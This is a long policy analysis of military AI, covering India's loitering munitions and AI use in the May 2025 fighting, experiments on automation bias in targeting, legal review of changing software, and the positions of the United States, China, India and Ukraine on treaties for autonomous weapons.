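| Tata and Nibe munitions | Loitering munitions for the artillery | Ordered in August 2026 |
| Veloce and Rodeur | European-designed loitering munitions | Announced in June 2026 |
| Army attack swarm | Drones that attack as a group | Acquired in February 2023 |
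| Air force swarm | 200 drones | Ordered |
| Akashteer | Army air-defence network | In service |
| Sanjay and Trinetra | Combine sensor data and intelligence | Used in May 2025 |
| Drone-launched missile | Small guided missile | Tested in July 2025 |
| Military language model | Works with text and data | In development in October 2025 |

The army's largest published order for loitering munitions in 2026 went to Tata Advanced Systems and Nibe. When ANI's *Tata, Nibe Bag Rs 1,600 Crore Army Drone Tender* (2026) appeared in July, the companies had submitted the lowest bids for 840 munitions but did not yet have contracts. The ministry signed the contracts, worth Rs 1,577 crore, on 13 August. *Army inks Rs. 1,577 crore deals for long-range suicide drones* (Rana, 2026) reported that the ministry used a fast-track procedure and that the weapons would go to new drone regiments and batteries in the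 artillery.

If the contracts cover all 840, each munition costs about $205,000, including its share of the launchers and other equipment. That is nearly six times the price of the American LUCAS. The Pentagon planned to spend about the same total on its first 30,000 Drone Dominance drones, which are much smaller and have a far shorter range.

The contracts do not show whether the munitions are autonomous. Prokerala's *Defence Ministry signs Rs 1,577-crore contracts for Loiter Munition Systems for army* (2026) reports that the ministry described a system that can locate, track and engage targets. "Locate" could mean that an operator finds a vehicle on the drone's video, or that software finds and attacks it.

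The Agniveg seems better suited to targets that planners have already chosen. According to The Week's *Peacekeeper-Agniveg* (2026), it can fly 180 kilometres at 450 kilometres an hour to hit command centres, supply hubs and air-defence batteries. In trials with heavy jamming, at least half of the drones landed less than 5 metres from the aiming point, which is accurate enough to hit a building. But the full flight takes 24 minutes, and a mobile air-defence battery could have driven away by then. The trial result doesn't show whether the drone could find it again.

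The army also plans to buy 100,000 drones of various kinds over 12 to 18 months, according to ANI. That would be a big change for India, but at its planned 2026 rate, Ukraine would make that many in a little over five days.

Drone swarms have been part of the army's plans for longer. The army showed 75 drones working together at a parade in 2021 and acquired its first attack swarm in 2023 from the start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies. Joshi writes that the swarm can reportedly strike 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving columns of armoured vehicles. It is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the column first. In October 2025 all three services took part in what DW called India's biggest drone war games, which also tested defences against drones.

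Akashteer, built by the state company Bharat Electronics, links the army's air-defence radars and weapons. Its software combines the radar tracks into one picture and helps officers assign a gun or missile to each threat. This is decision support as long as an officer gives the order to fire. India used the network in the May 2025 fighting. The government's Press Information Bureau cited recovered pieces of Turkish drones, rockets and Chinese PL-15 missiles as proof that Indian defences had worked well. But wreckage doesn't show how many weapons got through or how much the software helped. The PL-15 is fired at aircraft, so one that missed its target would also have fallen to the ground.

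India's biggest investment in surveillance is in space. An Indian Express article in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025) describes a $3.2 billion programme for 52 satellites, with launches due to begin in 2026 and end by 2029. At the time, India was also negotiating with foreign companies for images. Its highest-resolution satellite, Cartosat-3, operated alone and could not pass over the same place often enough to follow a fast-moving battle.

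The role of AI is least clear in missiles. DRDO tested a drone-launched missile in July 2025, according to headlines in its *Newspaper Clippings* (2025). Such a missile can be semi-autonomous. India is also reportedly buying the SPICE 1000, an Israeli bomb-guidance kit that compares its camera's view with stored pictures. It was designed to hit a target that planners have already selected, even when satellite navigation is jammed.

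### The army's AI plans for 2026–27

In July 2025, *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) described an Indian army roadmap for AI that covered drone swarms, live battlefield monitoring, training simulations and information warfare. One immediate priority was to use language models to shorten long reports and chatbots to answer questions, so that officers could get through more information.

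In October 2025, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting with Pakistan, said that a military language model should be working within six months, or by about April 2026, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). That April, Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reported that the Indian company Sarvam AI and other start-ups were still in talks with the ministry about a Rs 300 crore centre for military AI. One purpose of the centre was to avoid depending on foreign models, a risk that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made more obvious.

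Many of the tools the army displayed at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 have little to do with weapons. Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) lists software that marks trainees' work and a mapping system for UN operations. Joshi also lists face recognition and a device that detects when a driver is getting sleepy. These count as military AI, and some may be more useful day to day than a swarm, but they have little bearing on who decides to use force.

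The air force has described its plans only in general terms. On 22 August, three days before the UN appeal, its chief, Air Chief Marshal Amar Preet Singh, said it was using predictive AI and digital twins (virtual copies of real systems) to forecast situations. Webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026) presents this as a way to improve planning and decisions.

### Foreign designs and imported parts

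India wants to make more of its own weapons, but "indigenous" often describes where a weapon is built rather than where it was designed. The Week's *Indian Army set to get indigenous 'search-and-destroy' loitering munitions* (2026) describes an agreement for the Indian company SMPP to make munitions from the European arms maker KNDS in India and offer them to the army, which had not ordered any. The "search-and-destroy" label may also be an exaggeration, because the article mentions satellite and inertial navigation, which can guide a munition to a set of coordinates but can't recognise a target there.

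Israel is an especially important supplier of this kind of technology. A Times of India article in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026) cites a report of $8.6 billion in Israeli arms deals with India for 2026, including guided bombs and several types of missile. The United States is supplying the 31 MQ-9B drones. Smaller orders more often go to Indian companies. The June 2025 contracts for surveillance drones and loitering munitions, worth Rs 295 crore, went to private Indian firms, according to a headline in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025).

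The Tejas fighter was designed in India but depends on American engines, and in February 2026 nine of the aircraft were waiting at the factory for them. Chips are a similar weak point for Indian AI. Joshi estimates that India has around 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train large models, while China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. The Indian figure covers the whole country, and a small recognition model for a drone needs only a few GPUs. The shortage matters more for language models, which the army also wants to control itself.

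Buying a foreign weapon also means relying on foreign software. If India cannot retrain the recognition model in an imported munition, it has to ask the manufacturer to do so whenever Pakistan changes its camouflage. India may also find it harder to check how the weapon chooses between possible targets.

### AI in the May 2025 fighting

On 7 May 2025 India launched Operation Sindoor, attacking sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It was responding to an attack by gunmen who had killed 26 people at Pahalgam. Both countries then used drones and missiles until they agreed to stop on 10 May.

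The clearest account of AI in the fighting comes from Sahni, who spoke to reporters five months later. ThePrint reported that the army had combined 23 software applications to get a full picture of the battlefield and assess damage after strikes. One of them, ECAS, analysed electronic signals. Trinetra, linked to the Sanjay surveillance system, combined intelligence and operational information. Another tool, developed with the national weather service, gave 72-hour forecasts so that gunners could allow for the weather, which can improve accuracy but does not help select targets.

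Sahni also said that the software had predicted the positions of guns and missile units along the border with 94% accuracy. The software combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Long records are useful because army units often return to the same positions and use the same radio and radar frequencies.

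The 94% figure could mean that 94% of the predicted positions were correct, or that the software found 94% of the units present, perhaps with many false alerts. Sahni did not explain how the army checked the result. Old records can also mislead, as the American inquiry into the Minab school strike suggested.

The army said it kept a human in the loop, according to Vision IAS's *AI widely used in Op Sindoor* (2025), a summary of the briefing. That statement was about decisions made with the help of AI and does not describe how India's loitering munitions behaved after launch.

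### Pakistan's claim at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that the May fighting was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. According to the UN record, he cited these munitions, along with fast cruise missiles able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads, as evidence of the dangers of AI. In a later UN statement, Pakistan referred more specifically to "autonomous loitering munitions".

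The best evidence for the claim is the type of weapon. The Times of India article reports that India used both the Harpy and the Harop, and Pakistan's military said during the fighting that it had shot down Harops. The Harpy, an older munition, finds and attacks radars without an operator's approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. If India used it that way, Asif was right about autonomy.

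The Harop is a weaker example, because it sends video to an operator, who can choose a target and call off the attack. India has not published flight records showing how it used either weapon. Pakistan also had reasons to put the case strongly, because it had just fought India and, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, Asif used the same speech to call for a ban on AI applications without meaningful human control.

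India replied in the same debate without addressing whether the claim was true. Its diplomat accused a neighbouring country of sponsoring terrorism and said that India was committed to using military AI responsibly (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

Asif had less reason to blame AI, because a Harpy can recognise a radar's signal without machine learning. It also targets equipment, so even if India did use autonomous munitions, they would not have been targeting people, which Guterres and Spoljaric warned about a year later.

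### What the 2024 framework requires

India's main published standard for military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched it with the head of DRDO on 17 October 2024. According to The Week (2024), it has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It also gives criteria for judging whether a system meets them, and separate guidelines suggest what developers should do at each stage of their work.

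For example, a team building software to recognise tanks could test it in fog and on camouflaged vehicles to show that it is robust. The team could also check whether an enemy could fool the software with a painted pattern. At the launch, Chauhan stressed the need to withstand such attacks (notice reprinted by DRDO, 2024).

Human oversight is not one of the five principles. A drone could be reliable, secure and well documented and still choose its targets without anyone's approval, although a developer might treat a stop button as part of safety, and transparency could help an officer question a proposed target. The American directive at least requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons.

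Indian officers have emphasised the human role more than the framework does. At the February summit, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the integrated defence staff, said that humans keep ultimate responsibility for command, particularly when force is involved. A commander could accept that responsibility for a Harpy attack without approving the particular radar it hits.

The framework is non-binding guidance. According to a text published by the law firm JSA, a lack of legal enforceability and poor coordination have held back India's policies on military AI. The ministry could make developers follow the guidelines by writing them into its contracts, and the services could refuse software that fails the tests, but neither step would give Parliament or a court a clear rule to enforce. In July 2026, Gowri (2026) was still proposing ways for India to regulate AI in defence comprehensively,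 in a paper for a Delhi centre that studies air power.

India opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but at the Security Council it cited the framework as its way of reducing the risks of military AI. The framework may well make Indian systems more reliable, though its principles leave the armed forces to decide whether a person must approve an attack.

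## Does human approval of a strike amount to human control?

Approval amounts to control only if the person has the time and information to judge the target, and can refuse. An officer who checks 50 machine-proposed targets an hour has 72 seconds for each. Recent experiments have not shown that military personnel simply obey machines, and some found the opposite, but none reproduced the workload of a large air campaign. For some weapons, limits set before launch give people more control than a decision in the last few seconds.

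### Approval, supervision and limits set beforehand

People can approve each attack, supervise a weapon and stop it if something goes wrong, or set limits beforehand on what it may attack, where and for how long. Official standards allow all three. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, the Pentagon calls for appropriate human judgment, Britain for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for a decision.

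| Situation | A person approves each attack | A person supervises | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts a drone's link | Possible only before the link fails | Impossible | Still apply, if the software works |
| Missiles approach a ship | Usually too slow | Possible, but with seconds to act | Work well at sea |
| Software proposes hundreds of targets | Possible, but perhaps hurried | Weak, because silence counts as consent | Can restrict what reaches the list |

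A pilot who marks a truck has approved the attack, but once jamming cuts the link, she can no longer call it off. If the link fails before she has found a target, a strict approval rule prevents the attack. Limits set before launch still work without a link. For example, her commander could allow the drone to attack only armoured vehicles, within one square kilometre, for ten minutes. He has real control if he knows that civilians have left the area and that the software can tell a tank from a tractor, but otherwise he has only limited where the drone can make a mistake.

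Missile defence leaves even less time. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes 27. If five arrive together, the crew can hardly approve every shot. But they can leave the system off until they expect an attack, restrict it to fast objects heading for the ship, and watch for errors.

A human decision is not always safer than a machine's. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

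An officer can approve each strike from a list of proposed targets, but other people's earlier choices determine what is on the list. A commander sets the software's confidence threshold and decides how much civilian harm is acceptable. Israel's Lavender system is a disputed example. Journalists reported in 2024 that officers had approved its proposals after about 20 seconds, and the Israeli military called the figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the most important decision before officers saw any proposals.

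### How much time is left for each target

On 20 October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare. He said AI was shortening the time between finding a target and striking it, and letting forces attack far more targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). Many of the systems are also opaque, which he thought made errors and unintended escalation more likely.

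Software can leave too little time for human judgement even if a person approves every strike. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that US Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. The unit she studied had a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. If they shared the work equally, each would make about 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If phone calls and handovers took ten minutes of the hour, the time per decision would fall to 60 seconds.

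The average leaves little time for difficult cases. If five of the 50 proposals need five minutes each, the other 45 get about 47 seconds each. If 12 need five minutes, they take up the whole hour and leave 38 unreviewed. Sending a drone for another look at a single target could take more than five minutes.

The table applies the same sum to other workloads. A "post" is one reviewer's seat, staffed day and night.

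| Workload | Posts sharing it | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days, as in Iran | 1 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 1,000 targets in a day, as at the start of that war | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day | 1 | 17 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day | 20 | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |

The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Capacity can exceed the number of strikes, and American forces probably had many reviewers for the strikes in Iran. But the figures for Iran count only the targets they hit, and officers also had to check any proposals they rejected, which would leave less time for each.

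Some of the time that software saves would have gone to collecting data, not to making judgements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", because people can still check the software's labels. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but it doesn't show how well people check the labels.

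Shyam Sankar of Palantir, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. In the latest war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is five minutes per target. The older method took at least nine days of one person's time per target, and by Cukor's estimate more than three hours of that would have been analysis. Both men have reasons to praise the software, and their figures are rough, but together the figures suggest that people now spend less time thinking about each target, as well as less time on paperwork.

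According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), Manson also interviewed an officer who had been sceptical at first but described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He could see little about why the machine had flagged each target.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew more.

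In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

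Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%).

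Both groups failed to follow correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected distrust or confidence in a first answer.

The cadets' advantage may come partly from being better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A bigger limitation of the study is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer working through a target list usually sees the proposal first and may never form an independent view.

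*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people closer to the real job. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who worked on the study, explained in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer rather than software. More detailed information removed the difference. The added detail may help people judge a target, but a persuasive explanation could also lead them to approve a wrong one.

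Other experiments have had mixed results. In two simulations in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants' accuracy fell by about 20% when a robot gave them random advice. They were less willing to change their minds about people they had identified as civilian allies than about those they had identified as enemies, so it was harder to persuade them to kill than not to kill. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels did not significantly affect decisions to shoot in simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw themselves.

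Incentives may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. If so, professional officers should avoid automation bias fairly well.

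But a long target list has features that encourage over-reliance. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. An officer who can accept a target with one click but must write a reason to reject it faces the same temptation. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people over-relied more on software that was always highly accurate than on software whose accuracy varied. The effect of time pressure is less certain, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, cites studies with conflicting results.

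The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine proposes, but they also give little reason to think that an officer will examine her 400th target of the week as carefully as a cadet examines ten pictures.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on anyone planning an attack. Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a block of flats.

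- **Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objects. The launcher is a lawful target, but the flats and the families in them are not.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- **Precaution** means taking feasible steps to check the target and reduce the harm, for example by using a smaller weapon or waiting, and calling off the attack if the situation changes.

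Software can help most with distinction, because it is trained to recognise objects. Proportionality is harder. A confidence score of 0.94 means that the object is probably a launcher, but whether destroying it is worth the risk to people in the same building depends on what the launcher could do in the next hour and how many people are at home. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to make this judgement beforehand for every attack it might carry out, which is realistic only for a small area and a short time.

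Even if every strike is lawful, the total number of strikes may be a problem. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies have often spared lawful targets because they could not find or reach them all. In his example, people might identify 100 targets a year, while an AI system might identify 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He suggests stricter rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike illegal if civilian harm passes a fixed threshold. He admits that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians, and that his argument is theoretical.

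More strikes may not bring victory either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". People can approve targets one at a time without asking whether the whole campaign makes sense.

### Reviewing a weapon whose software keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. The United States and India have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews.

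Software may change much more than a bomb does in the year after its legal review. Probasco reports that Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles and quickly improved an algorithm when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made it less accurate. Such updates are good engineering, but they may leave the lawyers' conclusions out of date.

An update could halve the share of tanks a drone misses, from 20% to 10%, but raise the share of buses it mistakes for military trucks from 1% to 3%. The drone's average score might improve, but an attack near a bus route would be three times as dangerous for passengers. Lawyers who had accepted the old version for use there might reject the new one. Fully reviewing every update would be slow, and Ukrainian developers may retrain a model within weeks. A more practical rule would require a new review when errors involving protected people or objects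 pass a set level, or when developers add a new type of target.

It is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software, which does not itself fire weapons. The Cove's article notes that legal scholars are still debating the question, and proposes a new review whenever such a system's model is "updated, retrained, or replaced". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an army may have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to support Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. If governments took the same view, each new language model in Maven could need a legal review.

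### The case that autonomy strengthens control

Supporters of military AI argue that a machine feels no fear, anger or exhaustion. A soldier who thinks he is about to die may shoot too early, but a drone can wait for a clearer view because an army can accept losing it. The Vincennes case supports this. Kraus describes a Maven team member who blamed delays to the project for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven. Another, who had witnessed a deadly attack on friendly forces in 2011, said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

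Neither claim can be tested now, and Maven's own early record is mixed. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, yet more than half of its detections at the time were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. It also describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Nobody would have attacked the men without Maven's detection. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but people misjudged who was inside.

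Better records are a stronger argument, because a weapon that logs its choices gives investigators more evidence than a soldier's often poor memory of a firefight. But a jammed drone may destroy its log when it explodes, and any records that survive help only if somebody examines them. Brian Hudson argued in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review of the Barisha attack but never released the results.

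Software can also keep to limits more strictly than a person. A drone with a working boundary turns back at the edge of a village even if soldiers from its unit were killed there that morning. But software can only enforce limits on things the drone's sensors can measure, such as position and time. Australian researchers have proposed designing weapons to avoid protected objects and recognise signs of surrender. Recognising a large red cross on a roof is realistic, but a wounded man who has stopped fighting may look much like one who is taking cover.

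### The case against, and how supporters answer

Opponents worry first about unpredictable behaviour, since a recognition model can fail in scenes unlike its training data. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2026 that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Supporters can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too, and that engineers can test a narrow recognition model thousands of times. That is true, but soldiers do not all make the same mistake. If an army puts one faulty model on 10,000 drones, they may all misread the same kind of vehicle on the same day, before anyone notices the fault.

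Another objection is that an autonomous weapon that targets people violates their dignity, because it treats a person as a shape or a patch of heat and no human considers whether that person should die. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't see its victims either, and death by a shell is no less cruel than death by a drone. But with artillery, someone had a reason to attack that place at that time and could still have decided against it. The objection is strong against a drone that targets people but weak against one that targets radars. Many people seem to share the intuition. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on military dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

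The most practical problem is deciding who is responsible. If an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance, investigators may find that the programmer met the specification, the testers followed the rules and the commander had no reason to expect the error. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers will take less care if they can blame their software, and that they will lose the habit of making moral judgements.

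Military law partly settles who is responsible, because commanders are responsible for preventing and punishing violations by their forces, and states remain responsible for what their armies do. Armies can also assign responsibility before an attack. The Cove's article suggests that an operator should read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before a commander approves a strike. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes.

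These steps would make it clearer who had decided, but they also take time. In the article's scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target, and her legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The commander didn't build the software and can't fully audit it. If the strike goes wrong, the army can hold her responsible, though she had little chance to discover the mistake. The article reminds officers that they can refuse, but they have a real choice only if their superiors accept that some targets will get away.

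## Do the four governments accept binding rules on autonomous weapons?

None of the four has accepted the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric asked for in August 2026. The United States opposes a treaty, and India wants a political document first. China would ban a kind of weapon that hardly exists, and Ukraine has called for global rules but abstained in a 2024 vote on the subject. In November the 128 parties to the CCW agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Russia did the most to prevent a stronger decision.

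### How the four governments voted

The UN General Assembly adopted Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the recorded votes show where a government stands. The Geneva talks may not, because a government there can stay silent while another country objects.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Ukraine | India |
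|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | For | Against |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Not against | Not against | Not against |

The first two rows come from the roll calls on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the 2024 resolution of the same name. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that opposed the text or abstained. India and Ukraine are not listed, so each either voted for it or did not vote. The 2026 figures are for the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes some weeks before the full Assembly.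 The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States changed sides after President Trump returned to office. The wording of the 2025 resolution hardly explains the change, since it asked the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the text as disappointingly modest. The 2026 text went further, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", yet support in the First Committee rose from 156 to 163 states.

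Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania joined Ukraine in moving from a yes vote to an abstention in 2024, which suggests that governments close to Russia had begun to worry about limiting their own defences. A year later only Poland still abstained. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the states that had opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI.

A dispute about where to hold the talks may also have affected the votes. The 2024 resolution set up consultations outside the CCW, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution did not renew the consultations and gave priority to the CCW's work. This change removed one of India's main objections and may be why India no longer opposed the text or abstained.

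### China's five traits

China has told the expert group since 2018 that it wants to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little, although its position sounds closer to the August appeal than the American one does. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five characteristics of such weapons, and a 2022 working paper used the same five to describe "unacceptable" ones. The table applies them to the Harpy, an Israeli munition that India owns, and to an imagined drone that has no radio link and hunts for military trucks.

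| Trait | What China means by it | Harpy | Truck-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Yes, after launch | Yes, after launch |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Probably | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions or the target | No, it looks for radars | No, it looks for trucks |
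| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect | No | No, if its software is frozen |

Nearly every attack drone can kill, so the lethality trait excludes almost none of them. The second trait is stricter than it looks, because planners choose the area and the type of target before launch, and a government could argue that this is human control over part of the task.

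A manufacturer could avoid the third trait by adding a shutdown timer or a radio link for calling off the attack. The link might be enough even if jamming would probably cut it.

No weapon with a working target profile has the fourth trait. A weapon that attacked regardless of the target would hit its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's, so no army would want it. It would also break the existing rule of distinction.

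The last trait describes a machine that changes its own abilities in the field, much like the self-writing software in the 2023 joint appeal. Attack drones do not normally do this, because people choose the training data and install each new version.

China's papers present the five characteristics as a minimum, so on the natural reading a weapon must have all of them to be unacceptable. Both weapons in the table lack the last two. China also describes an acceptable weapon, which may be highly autonomous but stays under human control, obeys the law of armed conflict and lets people suspend it at any time. The truck-hunting drone doesn't fit that description either, because nobody can suspend it. It belongs to neither category, and the same is true of many of the weapons that Russia and Ukraine might soon use.

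Other governments have proposed similarly narrow definitions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, France once defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can modify their own programming and set their own goals, and Russia described them in 2022 as future weapons not yet on the battlefield. Experts have warned that such definitions distract from the weapons armies already have.

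China has been more open than the United States to new law. It has doubted whether existing law is adequate and supported discussing an additional protocol, and in 2024 it suggested a tiered approach based on its five traits. A binding protocol on those terms would place almost no limits on the PLA or on the other three countries' militaries. Those three countries might well sign it for that reason, but it would not restrict the weapons that the ICRC is worried about.

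### India's case for existing law and the CCW

India voted against the 2023 resolution mainly because it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the General Assembly can pass a text by majority, but its resolutions seldom bind anyone. The CCW's expert group includes military, legal and technical specialists, as well as the countries building these weapons. Negotiating in several places at once might also duplicate work or produce conflicting rules.

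India wants a political instrument, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. This would be based on eleven guiding principles that the expert group agreed in 2019, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. India chaired the group in 2017 and contributed to the early work that led to the principles. It says it is willing in principle to negotiate binding arms treaties, but that countries must first agree on what they would regulate.

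Starting with a declaration has led to a treaty before. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty followed only four years later, in 1967, but both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted that treaty. The principles on autonomous weapons are already seven years old, and the United States and Russia now oppose negotiations. India's argument about definitions has also weakened, because the group agreed on a working description of the weapons in September 2026.

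India also has military reasons for caution. It has long, remote borders where an enemy could jam its radio links, and it has asked other governments not to stigmatise the technology. A political declaration would let it keep using weapons like the Harpy. In the CCW, India could also block a proposed protocol it disliked, which it could not do in the General Assembly.

### The American objection to a treaty

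The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

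The United States was reluctant to accept new law even before that. Under President Biden, it joined Britain, Japan, Australia and others in supporting prohibitions and regulations based on existing law. Such a rule might forbid an autonomous weapon designed to attack civilians, which existing law already prohibits. But the Biden administration took part in the wider talks and voted for the resolutions.

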